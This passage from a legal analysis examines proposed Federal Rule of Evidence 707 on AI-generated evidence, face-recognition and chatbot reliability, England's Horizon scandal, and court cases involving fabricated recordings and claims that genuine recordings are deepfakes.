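Bellin would nevertheless extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer could then not repeat the match unless an exception applied. Bellin considers the existing framework surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. Under that framework, if an airline's chatbot told a passenger that a flight was cancelled for lack of crew, the passenger could use the statement against the airline, much as if an employee had made it. Other parts of the framework make no sense for a machine, such as the exception for words blurted out under stress. A face match would likely have to come in under Rule 807, which admits hearsay with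 sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A judge would have to look at how well the system performs in tests, much as under Rule 702. The practical difference is that hearsay is excluded by default.

### Two drafts of Rule 707

The committee chose to build on the law on expert testimony, but it wrote a separate rule because it did not want to amend Rule 702 again so soon after the 2023 change. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee rewrote the draft after receiving public comments.

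| | Published August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| When it applies | A party offers the output without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness testified to it | The same |
| Test | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same requirements, written out: helpfulness, sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, reliable application |
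| Does the proponent need an expert to get it admitted? | The text does not require one | "Ordinarily" yes, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof |
| Notice to the other side | Only discussed in the committee's note | Required, early enough to give a fair opportunity to respond |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge may take as given under Rule 201, such as distances on Google Maps |
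| Definition of the technology | None | A system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" |

The name change matters because "machine-generated", read literally, covers faxes and emails. The original exemption for simple instruments was meant to limit the rule, but it left judges to guess whether a breath-alcohol machine, for example, qualified.

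The committee had three options for when to require an expert. The strictest required one at trial, which would have merged Rule 707 into Rule 702. Another required one only to get the evidence admitted. The members preferred the version in the table, which presumes that the proponent needs an expert to get the evidence admitted but allows for convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate instead. Even when an expert is needed, that person may never appear before the jury. Roth noted that the draft refers to "providing" an expert, and took this to allow an affidavit at the pretrial stage. The officer could then present the match at trial without the expert.

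The draft note concedes that the opponent may find such evidence hard to attack. It suggests using contrary reports, data and expert testimony, or showing that the program has given inconsistent answers. It also encourages judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Jurors given that instruction still wouldn't know how often the particular machine is wrong, so a judge who admits a match without a live expert would do better to have its error rate read out too.

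Some academics would also abolish the weaker test in Rule 901(b)(9). Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has proposed this, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal against federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. The committee's redraft keeps the rule, and its note would only add a reminder to judges that meeting it does not prove reliability. Under this more modest change, parties who only want to authenticate an ordinary computer record do not need to look for a new rule.

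### What the judge would check

The note lists several factors for judges to consider. The committee's example of AI output, a program's comparison of two works of art for similarity, shows how these factors might apply in a copyright suit over a cartoon character.

The judge would start with the training data. If the developers trained the program mostly on photographs of oil paintings, its score for two line drawings may mean very little. The tests must also resemble the case. A program that catches exact copies 99 times in 100 could still be very poor at detecting loose imitation, which is what copyright lawyers usually argue about. The note uses "function creep" to mean using a tool for something its makers didn't intend.

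The judge would next ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. If the vendor updates the program every month and discards the old version, the opponent can't rerun the comparison. The judge would then ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside researchers can get access to it, for example through a research licence. Finally, the opponent should receive the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. A score of 87 out of 100 would not be enough on its own, just as a human art expert could not give a score without explaining it.

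Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and prove a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Since hardly anyone can fully explain how a large neural network reached a particular answer, this exception will matter much more than the general rule. That emphasis seems right, because a method that is wrong a third of the time should not be admitted however persuasively it is explained, and a well-tested method deserves consideration even if its inner workings are obscure. But admission then depends almost entirely on the quality of the tests, which the vendor has often run itself.

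### A face match

The redraft applies well to a face-recognition match. The system predicts that two pictures show the same person, and a human witness who used specialised methods to reach that conclusion would need to satisfy Rule 702. The prosecutor would have to give notice and could no longer introduce the match solely through the testimony of the officer who ran the system.

The check on validation could then be decisive, because a test of one-to-one comparisons doesn't validate a database search unless somebody calculates how many false matches the search would produce. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the system wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons. If detectives search a database of two million photographs, that rate produces about 20 false matches on average, although it sounds excellent for comparing one face with one passport. Even if the search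 also finds the robber's photograph, any one match has only about a 1 in 21 chance of being the robber, before the jury considers any other evidence.

Training data also affects reliability. In tests of face recognition software published in 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that rates of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100. An average error rate could therefore be far too high or too low for the defendant's demographic group.

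Some courts already order disclosure of this kind. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court required prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the face-recognition system behind the identification, including its error rates. The defence obtained this under the ordinary rules on disclosure in criminal cases, without needing a new evidence rule.

### A chatbot's damages figure

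*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a case in the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, which handles wills and trusts. A beneficiary complained about how a trustee had handled a property in the Bahamas, and called an expert, Charles Ranson, to calculate what the trust had lost. He had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check the figures, but could not remember the prompt, identify the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its answer. He insisted that people in fiduciary work generally accept such tools, but offered nothing to support this.

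Judge Jonathan Schopf then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but said that any difference called the tool's reliability into question. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing.

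The three answers differ by about 0.3 per cent, much less than opposing damages experts usually do. Schopf was still right to be concerned, because the calculation has one correct answer for any given set of fund returns, and a spreadsheet gives the same result every time. But three identical answers could also have been wrong, and checking one answer against the fund's published returns would have been more informative. Newer chatbots can write and run a short program to do the calculation. The party could then offer that program, which anyone can check, without relying on the chatbot.

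Rule 707 would not have applied to *Weber* even in a federal court, because Ranson was an expert witness and Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on a chatbot. If the beneficiary had instead printed Copilot's answer and submitted it, the redraft would have applied, because a damages calculation is ordinary work for an accountant. With no record of the prompt and no tests, the printout would have failed the reliability requirement.

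### An upscaled video

The redraft's definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed before image generators were in wide use. The definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a generated image is not obviously any of these.

The definition arguably covers an upscaler anyway. Engineers would say that the program predicts the missing pixels, and the note describes AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from existing data. The definition also depends on what a system *can* do. A general chatbot can make recommendations, so a picture it draws is arguably a product of artificial intelligence even though the picture recommends nothing. This second argument doesn't cover a stand-alone upscaler, which only produces pixels.

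The opposing argument relies on the committee's other AI draft, Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which defines generative AI as creating synthetic content and expressly lists images, video and audio. A lawyer defending an upscaled clip would point out that the drafters mentioned images there but left them out of Rule 707. Adding the word "content" to the American definition would be an easy fix. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose earlier definition resembles the American one, added it to its list of AI outputs in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act also includes it.

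Even with that repair, the proponent could argue that Rule 702 would not apply "if testified to by a witness", because nobody can testify to two million pixels. The nearest human equivalent is an analyst saying that the blur in the suspect's hand is a gun, which is plainly expert testimony. The judge in *Puloka* applied the state's expert rule to an upscaled video, but an expert had come to court to defend that video. The case is harder when a bystander runs a clip through a phone app and says it shows what happened. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth suggested the wording "computer-generated conclusions" for the rule. That wording would suit the face match and the damages figure but might make this problem worse, because a sharpened picture is not itself a conclusion, even though the jury will certainly draw one from it.

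### The argument over whether to have the rule

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments on the published version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many opponents thought Rule 707 unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the Justice Department's representative had dissented in 2025, arguing that Rule 702 already covers machine-generated evidence. According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), the committee's examples were unlikely to occur because a party would be taking a foolish risk by offering AI output without an expert. By May 2026 the Justice Department was telling the committee that it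 would rather have no Rule 707, and that trial judges could require experts under Rule 611. Rule 611 is a weak basis for this because, although it lets judges control how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence, it contains no standard of reliability.

In a comment on the website of the law firm Becker (2026), a past chair of The Florida Bar's Business Law Section, writing in a personal capacity, disputed the premise, arguing that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. This is true, but it is also why the gap exists. If a match were testimony, Rule 702 would already apply and the committee's work would be unnecessary.

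The most common complaint about the text was that it was too broad. The costs of a broad rule would fall heavily on plaintiffs and prosecutors, who have to prove their cases. An injured cyclist, for example, might have to pay an expert to get routine data from a car into evidence. Even the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group that usually wants judges to be stricter about experts, objected that "machine-generated" includes technology that isn't AI. It also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

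That last fear had some basis in the published text, which set out how to get AI output admitted and did not require an expert. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* presented the same feature as an opportunity for white-collar defendants, who would have a "defined pathway" for offering an AI-driven forensic accounting report. Roth replied to critics in a February letter that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the law, but a rule can still change behaviour by alerting lawyers to an option that few had considered. The redraft largely addresses the concern by normally requiring an expert.

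It is less clear whether anyone has been using the gap. The Justice Department calls the problem anticipatory, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were already seeing it. Both sides may be describing their experience accurately. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a face match can put heavy pressure on a defendant without a judge ruling on it, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know how a system works may not object. A shortage of published rulings is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records the group's endorsement of the rule, on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

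On balance the supporters have the better case, mainly because criminal defendants often can't afford an expert to test the government's software. If the opponents are right that Rule 702 is already sufficient, a narrow Rule 707 would do little harm. The strongest objection to the redraft is that nobody has yet found a definition that judges can apply to tools that mix AI with ordinary software.

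### Where the project stands

The committee chose in May 2026 not to publish the redraft for a second round of comments. It decided to take the redraft to technologists and trial lawyers first, at its autumn meeting. When the judiciary published its next package of proposals in August, U.S. Courts listed changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider at the autumn meeting whether either AI rule was needed.

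The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes whose speakers included staff from OpenAI and Meta. The outlook for both drafts is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the pace of the technology and how to define AI. Bellin's abstract goes further and treats the published rule as dead, which is fair for the August 2025 text, but the redraft was still under consideration when the committee met in Boston.

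Even if proposed Rule 707 were revived, it would not take effect for years. Furman told the committee in May that a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Publication in August 2027 would push the date to December 2029, which matches the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, a defendant facing a printout presented by an officer must rely on Rules 403 and 901(b)(9), and on persuading the judge that Rule 702 applies anyway.

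### England's presumption that computers work

English law took almost the opposite approach. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it with effect from April 2000. Judges then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

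The Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Seema Misra's defence challenged Horizon and asked for more data about it, but a jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

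The presumption was one cause among several. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew, and many defendants had pleaded guilty. But the presumption made the failure to disclose far more damaging, because a defendant needed evidence of a fault to displace it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. The American draft's questions about records, access and disclosure are aimed at the same imbalance.

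Reform has been slow here too. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and hoped to exclude routine items such as digital photographs and text messages from any change. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed changing the law sooner through a data bill, but Parliament passed the bill in June 2025 without that change.

The presumption that a computer was working properly is less useful for AI, even when it is true. If a till is working properly, it is reasonable to infer that its total is correct. But a face-recognition system can work as designed and still return the wrong person, because its designers expected some false matches and chose how many to tolerate. A defendant who searched the code and found no bug would still not know whether the match was correct.

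## Fabricated recordings offered as genuine

A fabricated recording gets into a case because someone has described it falsely, whereas a face-recognition system can return the wrong person without anyone lying. In the cases known so far, the suspected makers usually had a personal stake in the outcome and needed little skill. Online services can clone a voice from less than a minute of speech or make a single photograph appear to talk, and most people have many more recordings and photographs of a former partner on their phones than these services need.

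### Where a fabrication enters a case

People usually know at once when a recording of them is fake, so it matters whether they see or hear it before an officer or a judge acts on it. At trial, the opponent can object to an exhibit before the jury sees it. Earlier in a case, the opponent may be absent, and Rule 1101 exempts grand juries, arrest warrants and bail hearings from almost all of the Federal Rules of Evidence, including the rule on authentication.

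| How the fabrication enters | Who examines it first | What it has to satisfy | Can the opponent respond first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the police | An officer | Probable cause for an arrest | Seldom |
| Grand jury | The prosecutor, then the grand jurors | Probable cause for a charge | No |
| Request for an emergency family order | A judge | Usually a sworn statement | Often not |
| Exhibit to a written motion | The opponent and the judge | A sworn declaration of what it is | Yes, in writing |
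| Trial exhibit | The opponent and the judge, then the jury | Rule 901(a) or its state equivalent | Yes |

### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

The best-documented fabrication comes from a lawsuit that Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, brought against the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment, a decision in their favour without a trial, and filed videos, photographs and messages in support. Kolakowski came to suspect that someone had used generative AI to create or alter nine of the exhibits.

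Two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, purported to show a witness named Geri Haas. Because Haas was not a defendant, the company could not say from its own knowledge whether she had spoken the words. But the plaintiffs had also filed exhibit 36, which appeared to show the real Haas, and the judge compared the three. According to Berman, who quotes the order at length, the judge found that the accent, pauses and gestures in exhibit 36 were vastly different from those in the other two. The figures in 6A and 6C spoke in a monotone, and their mouths did not match their words. The judge had also noticed that the video seemed to loop.

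At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that on 11 July the judge ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and explain why she should not end the case.

They answered that exhibit 35 showed Instagram messages and exhibit 40 showed a Zoom group chat, but both had the same menu bar at the bottom, and the lettering in exhibit 40 looked altered. Exhibit 7, supposedly photographs from a Ring home-security camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge concluded that someone had pasted him in.

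She also examined the metadata, the information stored with a file, such as which device recorded it. It included entries that cameras do not normally add, such as a copyright claim, and she suspected that someone had inserted them later. Maridol Mendones had declared that AI was used in the Haas videos and that Haas had supplied them. But the metadata for exhibit 6A listed the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, and Apple's own AI features require a much newer phone. The judge therefore found the explanation unbelievable.

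This part of the reasoning is weak. Many websites can make deepfakes, so nobody needs Apple's features to do it. The old iPhone could also have filmed a deepfake playing on a computer screen, and the camera details would then be accurate. Berman compares the point to *Rossbach v. Montefiore* (2021), in which a plaintiff said that a harassing text message had appeared on her iPhone 5, and an expert showed that the phone could not have displayed one of the message's emojis. That proof was much stronger, because the plaintiff's story depended on what that phone could do. In *Mendones*, the comparison with exhibit 36 is good evidence that the videos were fake, but the phone's age is little evidence of who made them. The number of altered exhibits and the plaintiffs' implausible account of the messages better support the finding that they acted deliberately.

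Kolakowski thought a monetary sanction was not enough, because deepfakes went beyond the invented case citations that other courts had dealt with. She also declined to refer the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution, which she called "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". She considered it "effectively toothless" to exclude the fakes or to decide against the plaintiffs on the issues the fakes concerned, because other fabrications might go undetected. She was still suspicious of four other submissions and said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

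She dismissed the case with prejudice as a terminating sanction, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. They had contested her tentative ruling but did not appear at the hearing on 9 September, when she made it final. The same court upheld the sanction in November, according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025), which describes the suit as a landlord-tenant case.

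Dismissing the case was reasonable, though harsh, since the plaintiffs may have had a genuine grievance despite the fake evidence. If the judge had excluded only the exhibits she could identify as fake, the plaintiffs would have lost nothing by submitting them, and the defendants would have had to pay to check the rest.

The fakes were also poor. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* shows a more convincing version that CivAI, a non-profit group, made with a popular consumer AI model. A fake of that quality based on Haas's real face and voice might have passed the comparison, which was possible only because the plaintiffs filed exhibit 36.

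### An informant's evidence in Texas

In a federal case in western Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case without explaining why, and no judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant then pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. The details became public only at the informant's sentencing on 21 January 2026, by which time nobody disputed that the evidence was false.

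The case became more widely known through a survey of judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The Center's memo on the survey appears in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The survey asked about challenges to deepfakes, which it defined as AI creations, and one of the few judges who had faced one mentioned this case. But the memo refers only to "false audiovisual evidence" and does not explain what the material showed, how the informant made it or how prosecutors discovered it was false. Nobody has shown that generative AI was involved. The informant could have edited a real recording or had someone impersonate the suspect.

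Either way, the authentication requirement in Rule 901 did not protect the accused at the indictment stage, and the prosecutors apparently believed their informant. The main safeguard would have been for investigators to check the recording, for example by asking for the original device or comparing the recording with phone records and the suspect's known movements.

### Police reports and family disputes

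Several recent fabrications involve still images or text messages, which are easier to make than recordings and enter cases in the same ways. In Florida, sheriff's deputies arrested Melissa Sims, a nurse, after her former boyfriend accused her of attacking him. While she was under an order not to contact him, he allegedly produced AI-generated text messages that appeared to come from her, and she was jailed for breaking the order. She spent two days in jail according to the National Center for State Courts, or 24 hours according to WFTV, a local television station. Prosecutors dropped the charges after eight months. "No one verified the evidence," Sims said. The claim that AI made the messages is still an allegation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379* words it as one.

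Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, caught another fake much sooner. In October 2025 a woman reported that a stranger had broken into her home, then called again to say he had sexually battered her. She showed officers a picture of the supposed attacker, but they found no evidence of a crime. Gadget Review's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim* reports that investigators found the AI-made picture in a deleted folder, dated several days before the alleged attack. She pleaded no contest to making a false report, according to The Independent's *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story* (2025). The picture apparently showed no real person, which probably made a wrongful arrest less likely.

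Family courts are especially exposed to fabricated recordings because judges often have to decide quickly whether a parent is dangerous, and the parents may be the only witnesses to what happened at home. The best-known example is a custody dispute in an English court that the lawyer Byron James described in 2020. The mother produced a recording in which the father, James's client, seemed to threaten her. James's side obtained the original audio file and found from its metadata that someone had edited it to add words the father had not used. The mother had apparently relied on software and online tutorials. James and others called the recording a deepfake, but ordinary audio editing could have produced it.

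The father could afford to have the file examined. In Fox Business' *Getting divorced?*, the family lawyer Michelle O'Neil asks what happens to parents who cannot. She says judges mostly see faked documents, such as bank records and drug tests, though one judge told her of a falsified audiotape. Her account is second-hand, but it fits the Florida cases, since forging a document or screenshot takes less work than faking a video and can be just as damaging.

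In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, which began in family court with allegations of child sexual abuse, New York's highest court recently considered how much proof a video needs to be admitted. Weber (2026), in *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, thinks the decision has probably raised the bar for admitting video at trial. Lawyers discuss the case in connection with deepfakes, but that does not make the video a known fabrication.

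In China, a litigant submitted photographs to a court with an AI watermark in the bottom right corner, and the court imposed sanctions. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025) collects news reports of the case. Without the watermark, the photographs might have passed a first look.

### Penalties for offering a fake

Dismissal is a strong remedy against a plaintiff, and striking out the defence has much the same effect on a civil defendant. Dismissal does not work well in a custody case, because the judge still has to decide where the child will live. A parent caught offering a fake recording will usually lose credibility on everything else and may have to pay the other side's costs.

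A costs order can reimburse the opponent for the expert work that exposed the fake. But in the federal courts, *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) generally limits awards under a judge's inherent powers to the legal fees that the misconduct caused. An order is also of little use if the person who made the fake has no money.

Criminal charges depend on what the person did with the fabrication. Perjury requires a false statement under oath, so a litigant commits it by swearing that a fake video is genuine, rather than by making the video. In a Florida case that did not involve AI, prosecutors included perjury among the charges against a woman accused of faking threatening texts to get a restraining order, according to NBC Miami's *Woman Allegedly Faked Threatening Texts to Get Restraining Order Against Man*. Giving false evidence to investigators can be obstruction even if the person swears to nothing.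 California also makes it a felony to prepare false evidence for use in a legal proceeding, so Kolakowski's decision not to refer the Mendones plaintiffs did not bar prosecutors from acting.

English judges can punish someone for contempt of court for signing a statement of truth without honestly believing it. They can also send a case to prosecutors, as a High Court judge did in 2024 with Craig Wright, who had forged documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin. Penningtons' *Deepfakes, falsified evidence and family law* uses Wright's case to warn family lawyers about digital forgery. In China, the Supreme People's Court has issued opinions under which people who fabricate evidence with AI may face fines, detention or prosecution, according to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

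A fake discovered after judgment is harder to deal with. In a federal civil case, the loser normally has one year to ask the judge to reopen the judgment because of an opponent's fraud. A claim of "fraud on the court" has no fixed deadline, but judges interpret that phrase narrowly, and many require that a lawyer or court official was involved. A party who fabricated a recording alone might therefore keep the judgment if the opponent discovered the fake two years later.

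### What lawyers have to check

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbids a lawyer to offer evidence that the lawyer *knows* is false. A lawyer who learns afterwards that a client's recording is fake must take reasonable steps to correct the problem, including telling the court if necessary, even if the information is confidential. A lawyer who reasonably believes, but does not know, that a recording is fake may refuse to offer it but is not required to refuse. *Napue v. Illinois* (1959) also forbids prosecutors to obtain a conviction with evidence they know is false.

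All these duties depend on what the lawyer knows, so a lawyer who asks no questions may avoid them. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, however, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into its factual claims. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon federal case in which lawyers filed invented citations without checking them. The judge relied on Rule 11 and Oregon's version of Rule 3.3, struck their briefs and fined the lead lawyer. The judge also dismissed the clients' claims because a client seemed to have been involved.

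Citations are much easier to check than recordings. New Mexico's highest court found that a brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. Anyone could discover this by reading the trial record, but there may be nothing comparable to check a client's 20-second voicemail against. In *Rossbach*, the trial judge dismissed the case and sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer, but an appeals court set aside the lawyer's sanction in 2023 because the judge had not found that the lawyer acted in bad faith.

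Louisiana now requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. The requirement is in a new paragraph of article 371 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. The governor signed the bill adding it on 11 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 August, according to the bill's history in Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). The paragraph applies if a lawyer "knew or should have known" that evidence was false or artificially manipulated and offered it without disclosing this. A careless lawyer can therefore break the rule without acting in bad faith. Lawyers who violate article 371 can be punished for contempt and face professional discipline.

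Reasonable diligence would probably include asking the client to provide the original file and explain how they got it, and checking whether the recording fits other known facts. It should not require a forensic examination of every family video, which few clients could pay for. The word "manipulated" could cover a video that someone has only brightened, but a lawyer can deal with that by disclosing the change.

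Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* calls the law the "first inclusive statewide framework" for AI-generated evidence. That description is generous, since the provision is one paragraph in a general revision of civil procedure. It adds a duty for lawyers but gives judges no new test for disputed recordings. The duty also would not have applied to the Mendones plaintiffs, who represented themselves, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*

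Florida's Supreme Court adopted rules in 2026 that require both lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that the material they cite exists and is accurate, according to *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026). A similar certificate for recordings would at least make self-represented people state where a file came from, and expose them to sanctions if they lied. Pennsylvania instead made it a crime in 2025 to create or distribute a forged digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure someone. That law is not specific to evidence, but it can apply to a person who has made no sworn statement.

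### Fakes that nobody detected

The known fakes had obvious flaws, such as a robotic face or a watermark, partly because obvious flaws get fakes caught. Suppose litigants offer 100 crude fakes and 100 good ones, and courts catch 30 of the crude ones but only one of the good ones. Then 30 of the 31 known fakes (97 per cent) would be crude, even though half of all the fakes were good. Nobody could tell from the known cases that another 169 fakes had succeeded.

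Undetected fakes may well be uncommon. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based research group that works on authenticating digital records, concluded in June 2026 that deepfakes had yet to truly reach the federal courts. If many people were using them, some would presumably be clumsy, and more of those should have been discovered by now. This argument is weaker for state family courts, where many hearings are private and few judges publish their decisions. It also doesn't cover fakes used only to frighten an opponent into settling.

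Even detected fakes can leave little trace in court records. Another judge in the federal survey gave researchers the case number for a deepfake dispute, but they found nothing about the dispute in the court file. In the Texas informant's case, the file on the innocent person shows only that prosecutors dropped the charges, so a search for rulings on fabricated evidence would not have found it.

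## Claims that a genuine recording is fake, and who must prove what

Once people know that a good fake can go undetected, a party can attack a genuine recording by calling it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018, according to National Magazine. The claim is easy to make, but answering it may require an expert and a search for the original file. IBA's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* notes that such allegations add cost and delay even when the evidence is real.

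### How parties use the claim

The best-known example is *Huang v. Tesla*, a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. Huang's family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including a 2016 interview in which he said that Teslas could already drive more safely than a person. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not recall the details and that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. They offered no evidence that the interview, which Musk gave on stage in front of an audience, was a deepfake. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because accepting it would let famous people say anything in public and disown it later. The judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, and Tesla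 settled the case in 2024.

Tesla declined to admit that the interview was real, but did not say outright that it was fake. This tactic is safer because nobody can prove a refusal false. Two defendants in the January 6 prosecutions, Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, also raised the possibility that AI had created or altered video of them at the US Capitol. Courts convicted both. In Reffitt's case, the prosecution also had testimony from his son, so it did not have to rely on the video alone.

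Even a weak claim that a recording is fake can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), described in a memo that Capra wrote for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the plaintiff had sued after an altercation with casino security in Las Vegas. The plaintiff said that someone had inserted invented speech into the casino's footage and the police body-camera video, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's recording. The police department's systems administrator swore that the department had no means of adding footage, a forensic analyst wrote a report for the casino's side, and the judge watched the recordings in private. The plaintiff could not rebut this evidence and lost on the issue. Because the plaintiff had asked for a remedy for tampering, the plaintiff also had the burden of proof, which a party who merely objects to an exhibit usually does not have.

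Not everyone who claims a recording is fake is lying. The Las Vegas plaintiff may have sincerely misremembered a heated argument, and some defendants will be right. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant asked to inspect the government's wiretap equipment to show that recordings were fabricated. A federal judge in California refused, but left the defendant free to argue fabrication to the jury. Capra thought this less than ideal, because unsupported claims should not reach jurors. The refusal was also hard on the defendant, because an inspection might have produced support for the claim or shown that it had to be dropped.

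Judges can stop lawyers from casting doubt on recordings in general by excluding demonstrations of how easy faking is, as the trial judge did in *Peterson*, and by limiting what lawyers say in argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and a federal judge in New York threw out the verdict for the defence. Prosecutors do not have that remedy because they generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so in a criminal trial the judge has to stop an unfounded deepfake argument before or as the lawyer makes it.

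### *State v. Amyda*

On 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court decided whether a general claim about deepfakes was enough to suppress a video, in a case described in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She identified the defendant, Amyda, from details she recognised in the video: her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the video's digital history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

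Amyda first argued that the prosecution could not authenticate the video without a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. The only people known to have been in the room were the abuser and a sleeping woman, so this requirement would have excluded the video even if it was genuine. The court held that Iowa's version of Rule 901 allows authentication through circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive characteristics. The woman's testimony was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution said it did.

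The second argument relied on the best evidence rule. Iowa courts, like federal courts, generally accept a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer cited well-publicised deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged the growing danger of convincing fakes but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question, and it upheld the conviction.

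The result seems right, although the matching details prove less than they would have ten years ago. A fake made from real photographs will also reproduce the furniture and the tattoo, so how much the match proves depends on who could have had the source material. Many people might have a picture of a man's tattooed hand, but far fewer would have pictures of this woman's bedroom, the clothes she slept in and her body. A forger would have needed all of these, and a reason to send her the fake.

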